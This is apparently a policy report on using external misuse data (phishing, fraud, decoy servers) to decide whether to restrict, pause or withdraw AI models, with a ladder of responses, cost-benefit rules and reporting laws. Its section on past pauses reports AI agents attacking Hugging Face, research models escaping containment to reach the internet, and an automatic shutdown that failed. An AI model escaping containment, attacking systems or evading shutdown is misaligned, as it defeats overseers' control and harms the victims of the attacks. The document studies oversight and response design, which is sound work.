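One way to test a model's effect is to compare misuse before and after its release, but the comparison should allow for the existing trend. Suppose fraud complaints had been growing by 2% a month and stood at 1,000 at the release. On that trend, they would have reached about 1,061 three months later. If the actual figure is 1,150, only about 89 of the 150 additional complaints are above the trend and need explaining.

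The comparison assumes that nothing else changed the trend, which is often untrue. Meta sued Freenom, a supplier of free domain names popular with phishers, in late 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year. By January 2023 Freenom had stopped offering names, and phishing on its domains soon fell sharply, according to the Cybercrime Information Center. Someone who compared phishing on those domains before and after ChatGPT's release could have concluded that the chatbot reduced phishing.

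Frequent releases weaken the method further. If three companies each release a model every two months, a new one appears about every three weeks. A comparison of the four weeks before and after any one release would include about two others. Longer periods would include more, while shorter ones would miss criminals who take weeks to adopt a model and victims who take months to complain. The method is most useful when a release brings a specific new ability, such as convincing live voice cloning in a language that earlier models handled badly. The analyst can then look for a change in that kind of fraud alone.

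### Using staged access as a comparison

Companies could make their models' effects easier to measure by giving different groups access at different times. The groups still waiting show what would probably have happened without the release:

**estimated effect = change in the early group − change in the waiting group**

Suppose a fraud measure rises from 100 to 130 per million people in countries with early access, and from 100 to 120 in countries still waiting. The estimated effect of access is the difference between the two rises, 10 per million. A before-and-after comparison of the early-access countries alone would have given 30.

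The countries being compared need to have followed similar trends before the release, and phishing trends can differ widely. *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Proofpoint's phishing detections rose 4.5-fold in Europe in a year, compared with 1.5-fold globally. If a company had released a model in Europe first, researchers could have blamed the model for a difference that had other causes. Releasing the model in many countries, in random order, would reduce this risk.

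Crime can also cross borders. A scammer in a country with early access can target victims in a country that doesn't have the model yet, which would make the model's effect look smaller than it is. People in countries without access can also get the model early by hiding their location or buying an account abroad. Staging a release by country therefore works best for studying local crimes, or with data that record where the attacker was.

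Staging by user account avoids part of this problem. A company could randomly give half of its new accounts access to a model and make the other half wait a month. An indicator exchange like the one in the previous section could then count confirmed attacks linked to each group. The counts would need to be fairly large. If the exchange matched 30 attacks to the early group and 20 to the waiting group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five. With 300 and 200, chance would be very unlikely to produce a gap that wide.

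Criminals in the waiting group might buy access from the early group, and those who couldn't might switch to a rival's model. Such switching matters to anyone deciding whether to delay a release. Existing limited releases are less useful for this purpose because companies usually choose trusted partners, who already differ from ordinary users.

### Google Flu Trends and proxies that drift

A sensor can work well at first and then fail because the meaning of its data changes. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu activity from internet searches. Its engineers compared 50 million common search terms with past data on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that fitted best. Google could produce an estimate within about a day, while official US figures took one to two weeks.

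The service underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised its model. In early 2013, its estimate of doctor visits was about twice the official figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the estimate had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, but the researchers put more weight on Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggested searches, which can increase the use of particular terms without any change in illness. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

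Many signs of AI misuse could drift in the same way. How often fraud complaints mention "AI" depends on the news, and typical AI phrases become weaker evidence of AI writing as people pick them up. Choosing markers from thousands of candidates because they fit past cases is also risky, since some will have fitted by chance.

Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection from three-week-old official flu figures was more accurate than Flu Trends, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. A fast sensor for AI misuse also needs slower data to check it against. Each quarter, investigators could examine a random sample of fraud cases in detail and use the results to correct the weekly count.

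### The cost of watching many streams

A warning system that watches many streams will raise false alarms even if every test works as designed. Suppose it tests six streams every week, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm:

**6 streams × 52 weeks × 1% = 3.12 false alarms a year**

Suppose there is also one real event a year, which the system catches 70% of the time. It will then raise an average of 0.7 true alarms a year, so only 0.7 / (0.7 + 3.12), or about 18%, of its alarms will be true, although each test is "99% reliable" in an ordinary week. Picking out an interesting month after seeing the data creates a similar problem. June 2026 attracted attention partly because it was the APWG's highest month in more than three years.

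One remedy is to require at least two streams to raise an alarm in the same week. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall to about 0.08 a year, or one every 13 years. But the system also misses more real events. If six equally good, independent streams have a 70% chance of catching an event when any one of them can raise an alarm, each stream has an 18% chance of detecting it. The chance that at least two detect it is only 30%.

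Shared causes remove much of the remaining benefit. A news story can prompt both fraud complaints and phishing reports, and one faulty feed can put bad data into several databases. The table also includes a case in which a shared disturbance triggers at least two streams once a year.

| Rule | Shared disturbances a year | False alarms a year | Real events caught | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
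| Any one stream | 0 | 3.12 | 70% | 18% |
| Any two streams | 0 | 0.08 | 30% | 80% |
| Any one stream | 1 | 4.12 | 70% | 15% |
| Any two streams | 1 | 1.08 | 30% | 22% |

If one disturbance a year affects both streams, the two-stream rule is only slightly more trustworthy than the one-stream rule and catches fewer than half as many real events. Analysts should choose pairs of streams with different contributors and collection methods. Bank reports and decoy servers would make a better pair than the APWG and the Center.

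Data streams should also be compared by when the events happened, not when the data arrived. A decoy can record an attack within seconds, while a fraud victim may complain months later, so a rule that compared only the newest figures would miss many real matches. But waiting for the slower stream delays the alarm. An alarm about June that needed the APWG's confirmation could not have gone off before 28 August.

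## Deciding what an alarm should trigger

A warning system that waits months for confirmation will act too late to prevent much harm, but one that acts on every early signal will mostly respond to false alarms. It can reduce this problem by starting with responses that need few resources and are easy to undo, and requiring stronger evidence for the rest.

### A ladder of responses

The table lists six responses, from mildest to most severe. The evidence requirements are proposals, and the times are rough estimates for a model that runs on its developer's servers.

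| Response | Evidence needed | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | An unusual rise in one stream, after correcting for late reports | Immediate |
| Ask providers to search their logs | Details of confirmed attacks that providers can look up, or a rise in two independent streams | Immediate, though reviewers can't unread private conversations |
| Tighten safeguards | Log matches that show what criminals ask the model to do | Hours to days |
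| Restrict access | Log matches concentrated in certain accounts, customer groups or features | Days, or weeks for customers who must prove who they are |
| Stop widening a release | Good evidence that the model adds harm that other available models would not | Days |
| Withdraw a model | Good evidence of severe added harm that milder responses have failed to stop | Hours, but customers may take months to return |

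Log searches come early because they restrict nobody and produce the evidence that the more severe responses need.

Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a similar toolkit from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. The toolkit includes blocking suspected users, limiting how often people can query a model, switching off particular features and shutting the model down. These tools suit different crimes. For example, limiting queries would slow a mass phishing campaign but would hardly affect spies who need only a few dozen emails.

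The toolkit is of little use for open-weight models. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the decision to release one is effectively final.

### A rule for weighing the response

A simple rule can help to decide whether a response is worth its cost:

**act if: probability that the model causes the harm × expected harm × share the action would prevent > cost of acting**

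The expected harm is the damage the misuse would do over the period of the action if the model is the cause. The share prevented already allows for criminals who would switch to another model, so the analyst should not lower the probability for that reason too. The cost of the action includes lost sales and the harm to legitimate users, such as security teams that use the model to find flaws.

The figures in this example are invented. Voice-clone fraud rises after a company releases a new speech model, and the company considers withdrawing the model for four weeks.

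| | No substitute | Open-weight substitute available |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model causes the harm | 60% | 60% |
| Expected harm over four weeks | $50 million | $50 million |
| Share that withdrawal would prevent | 70% | 10% |
| Average harm prevented | $21 million | $3 million |
| Cost of withdrawal | $10 million | $10 million |
| Decision | Withdraw | Keep available |

Withdrawal is worthwhile here only if it prevents at least a third of the harm. This break-even point is useful because people who disagree about the exact share may still agree on whether it is above a third.

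A cheaper response can still be worthwhile when a substitute exists. If blocking the accounts linked to the fraud cost $200,000 and prevented 2% of the harm, it would save $600,000 on average.

The company could also wait for better evidence. Suppose that a week's investigation would raise the probability to 90% or lower it to 10%, and that costs and harm are spread evenly over the four weeks. If there is no substitute, the choices compare as follows.

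| Choice | Average benefit after costs |
|---|---|
| Withdraw for four weeks whatever the investigation finds | $11.0 million |
| Investigate for a week, then withdraw only if the evidence gets stronger | $10.1 million |
| Withdraw at once, investigate, and restore access after a week if the evidence gets weaker | $12.8 million |

The third choice is best because it prevents harm in the first week without committing the company to three more weeks. It would no longer be best if customers left for good after a brief withdrawal.

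The rule can also justify acting before anyone has observed harm. If an attack that would do $5 billion in damage has a 2% chance of happening, and withdrawal would prevent half the damage, then withdrawal saves $50 million on average. This figure depends heavily on the 2% estimate, which outside data can't supply for an attack that has never happened.

### What has led to pauses so far

The main pauses of 2026 all followed worrying behaviour by AI models during training, testing or internal use, rather than a rise in phishing, fraud or any other measure of outside misuse.

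| Pause | What stopped | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reported in July | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence of a new model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | A research model reached the internet through a gap in network restrictions |
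| Anthropic, after a review in July and August | Non-essential training, with some training environments frozen | Three escapes from outside security tests |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August pause in more detail. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. As reasons, it cited the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

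Outside evidence did play a part in August. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI says it did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later. The victim's report identified a specific attack that OpenAI could look up, so it was much more useful than a monthly total of cyberattacks would have been.

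Victims can't always give such a warning. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its three escapes by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Two affected companies had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

OpenAI's September pause began with an internal alarm. A research model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a way to contact a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) says OpenAI would resume only after confirming the fix and doing more security testing.

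These measures mostly paused development rather than releases. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API stayed available in September. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted a research prototype, but according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it had never planned to release that model. GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer precedent for pausing a release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back models, including Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

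### What controlled tests add

Controlled tests can provide evidence for a delay before criminals have had a chance to use a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without help. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

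The test conditions favoured the models. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. The result is good evidence of greater ability, but it does not show how often real attackers would succeed.

Comparisons between models are particularly useful for the decision rule. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. If evaluators gave the same challenges to the best open-weight models, they could estimate how much a pause would achieve.

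According to The Decoder, AISI sees the lead of closed models over open-weight ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. Withdrawing a model completely would take it away from those defenders too, so restricting access to trusted organisations may be better.

Analysts can also use test results to choose which data streams to watch. If a test shows a jump in a model's hacking ability, it would make sense to track the share of newly published severe security flaws that attackers exploit within 30 days. If that share stayed flat for months after the model's wide release, it would suggest the ability had not yet led to many more attacks, although well-hidden attacks would not appear in the data.

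### What company frameworks say

No AI company appears to have published a level of outside misuse at which it would pause or withdraw a model. Published thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards they require.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to using outside data. It says the company may learn of a possible safety incident from users, regulators, the press or activity outside its own platform. Staff then assess how severe the incident is and decide what to do. A serious incident can also lead OpenAI to update its published assessment of a model's risks. But the framework doesn't say how much phishing or fraud would require a particular response.

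This gap matters most for influence operations. The framework says that monitoring after release may deal with such manipulation better than testing beforehand, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing models for persuasion before release. OpenAI relies heavily on evidence from real use for this risk, yet it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and gives no measurable threshold.

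### What the law requires companies to report

Laws in the European Union, California and New York give governments some information about serious incidents. The laws differ in who must report and how quickly.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents | National authorities | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | No duty to publish reports |
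| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents | The EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Without undue delay; the Code sets limits of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
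| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers report safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports |

Other states may add to the list. CPO Magazine describes an Illinois bill with a 72-hour deadline and a yearly outside audit.

The reporting deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors carefully may have to report sooner than one that doesn't.

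The US laws are also too narrow to cover most of the misuse that outside streams record. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that they cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI recorded for 2025 would fall below that threshold even if a single incident had caused all of them.

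Some existing rules provide for the use of outside data. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. Under the EU Code, companies are expected to look for serious incidents in sources such as police reports, media coverage and incident databases. European rules also require companies to monitor their models or systems after release, using internal and external information, but do not specify how to analyse it. A regulator could require them to correct for late reports, measure exposure and publish error rates.

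Authorities can demand information too, but companies may resist. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A court may take months to settle such a dispute, which is far too long to wait when deciding about a release.

### Two proposals for better reporting

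*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) describes a faster system for risks to national security. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the model and require safety improvements from all relevant companies.

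This definition would cover near misses, as incident systems in aviation and nuclear power do. It would also make clear how to use outside data. For example, if a company had claimed that its model could not help novices run targeted phishing campaigns, several confirmed campaigns by novices would count as an incident, even if total phishing had not risen.

OpenAI's account of the September escape already follows similar reasoning. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," it wrote, and the escape exposed a gap in the controls behind that assumption. Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

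The weakness of Ortega's proposal is that companies write the claims. A vague claim, such as "the model does not materially increase phishing", would be hard to weaken with any evidence. Regulators could require companies to name the data that would count against each claim.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes a broader system modelled on the reporting of harmful events in medicine and transport. Companies would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while they and others could report lesser harms voluntarily. The paper warns that broad or unclear duties could overwhelm the system with poor reports. Amazon sent NCMEC more than a million unusable reports, which shows how easily this can happen.

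The comparison with medicine works better for accidents than for crime. Patients usually know which drug they took and can tell a doctor about a side effect, but fraud victims rarely know which model, if any, was involved. Connecting victims' reports to providers' logs would therefore require an indicator exchange.

Limited funding is another obstacle. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. A voluntary system might attract more reports than an agency with that budget could investigate.

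### How a pause changes the data

Once a model's release depends on a data stream, people have new reasons to influence that data. A company could send fake phishing emails that appear to come from a competitor's model, which would cost little compared with the sales at stake. Developers would also have reason to dispute definitions. For example, the California complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a pause depended on that count, each case could lead to a dispute over what "losing control" means.

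Attackers with early access to a model might also save a new technique until everyone has access, when their requests would be harder to spot and withdrawing the model would do the developer more harm. Low misuse during a limited release is therefore weak evidence that a full release will be safe, and monitoring should stay at least as intensive once the full release begins.

Competition creates a further problem, because each company can argue that criminals would switch to a rival's model. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Suppose two companies offer equally useful speech models, and the other figures match the fraud example. Withdrawing only one model would prevent 10% of the harm, saving $3 million at a cost of $10 million. Withdrawing both would prevent 70%, saving $21 million at a cost of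 $20 million, so withdrawal is worthwhile only if both companies do it.

Such coordination is difficult. TechSpot reports that support among AI leaders for slowing development has already contributed to an antitrust lawsuit. A government could order all companies to act, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

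Three safeguards would make manipulation and disputes less damaging:

- **Rules fixed in advance.** Before a release, the company or regulator should publish the measure, baseline, threshold and planned response. Any later change should apply only to future periods, so that nobody can redefine an alarm after it goes off.
- **An independent keeper of the data.** This organisation would receive the records, remove duplicates, check large contributors and hear disputes. OpenAI's pilot with outside assessors is a partial model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, although the assessors examine OpenAI's own models and safeguards.
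- **Expiry dates for pauses.** A pause might end after 30 days unless reviewers renew it on the basis of new evidence. Waiting for fraud to return to its old level could keep a model off the market indefinitely, since criminals may have moved to another one.

The company should not restore the model unchanged just because a pause has reached its expiry date. Before ending the pause, it could replay the criminals' requests and check whether its new safeguards block them. OpenAI used a similar method for its long-task model, replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

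### Automatic triggers and expert judgement

Automatic triggers are fast, and they make it harder for a company to ignore a warning just before a profitable release. In August, OpenAI adopted a version of this approach for serious internal alerts. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. By November, its systems could also pause research automatically when a model reached the internet, and stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

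This works well for internal alerts because reaching the internet is a clear event and briefly halting one training run causes fairly little disruption. A rise in fraud complaints, however, has many possible causes, and withdrawing a public model could disrupt millions of people. The September failure shows that even a well-defined trigger can break, so companies need to test their shutdown systems regularly.

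Experts can use information that a threshold leaves out, such as a change in a reporting form or a single large campaign. But they can be slow, and they may disagree about how much evidence is enough. A company's own experts also face commercial pressure. At OpenAI, an internal safety group handles disagreements about whether to disclose an incident, so outsiders may never learn what those disagreements were.

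It is probably best to automate the mild responses and have experts decide on the severe ones by a deadline. An alarm in one stream would automatically start an investigation. A second independent alarm would prompt a search of providers' logs. If the search found substantial misuse, an outside panel would have, say, ten days to recommend a response and publish its reasons. If the panel missed the deadline, the company would stop widening the release until the panel decided or the usual expiry date passed.

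A default pause would put pressure on the panel to decide and give the company a reason to cooperate. Some pauses would be mistaken, but applying them only to new customers would limit the harm they do. Full withdrawal should require an explicit decision, except when a confirmed attack is causing severe harm and only a shutdown would stop it.

### What each stream could support

A rise in one stream can support at most an investigation or a log search, because no single stream shows how much harm a model has added. Stronger responses require log matches, evidence of harm and tests of substitute models. A single severe, well-documented attack can justify a stronger response than the table suggests.

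| Stream | Highest response alone | Highest response in combination | Additional evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Investigate | Tighten safeguards | Log matches for large campaigns |
| Phishing emails and sites | Ask providers to search their logs | Stop widening a release | Log matches, rising losses and tests of other models |
| Malware collections | Ask providers to search their logs | Withdraw a model | Log matches, confirmed victims and tests of other models |
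| Decoy servers | Ask providers to search their logs | Restrict access | Log matches that identify the accounts behind the attacks |
| Bug bounty and vulnerability reports | Investigate | Tighten safeguards | Log matches and a rise in exploited flaws |
| Lists of exploited flaws | Investigate | Withdraw a model | Log matches, severe damage and tests of other models |
| Fraud complaints | Investigate | Withdraw a model | Log matches for saved messages or recordings, confirmed losses and tests of other models |
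| Bank reports of deepfakes | Ask providers to search their logs | Restrict access | Log matches for forged documents or faces |
| Disinformation collections | Ask providers to search their logs | Restrict access | Log matches and evidence that the content reached many people |
| AI incident databases | Investigate | Ask providers to search their logs | Original evidence from the cases |
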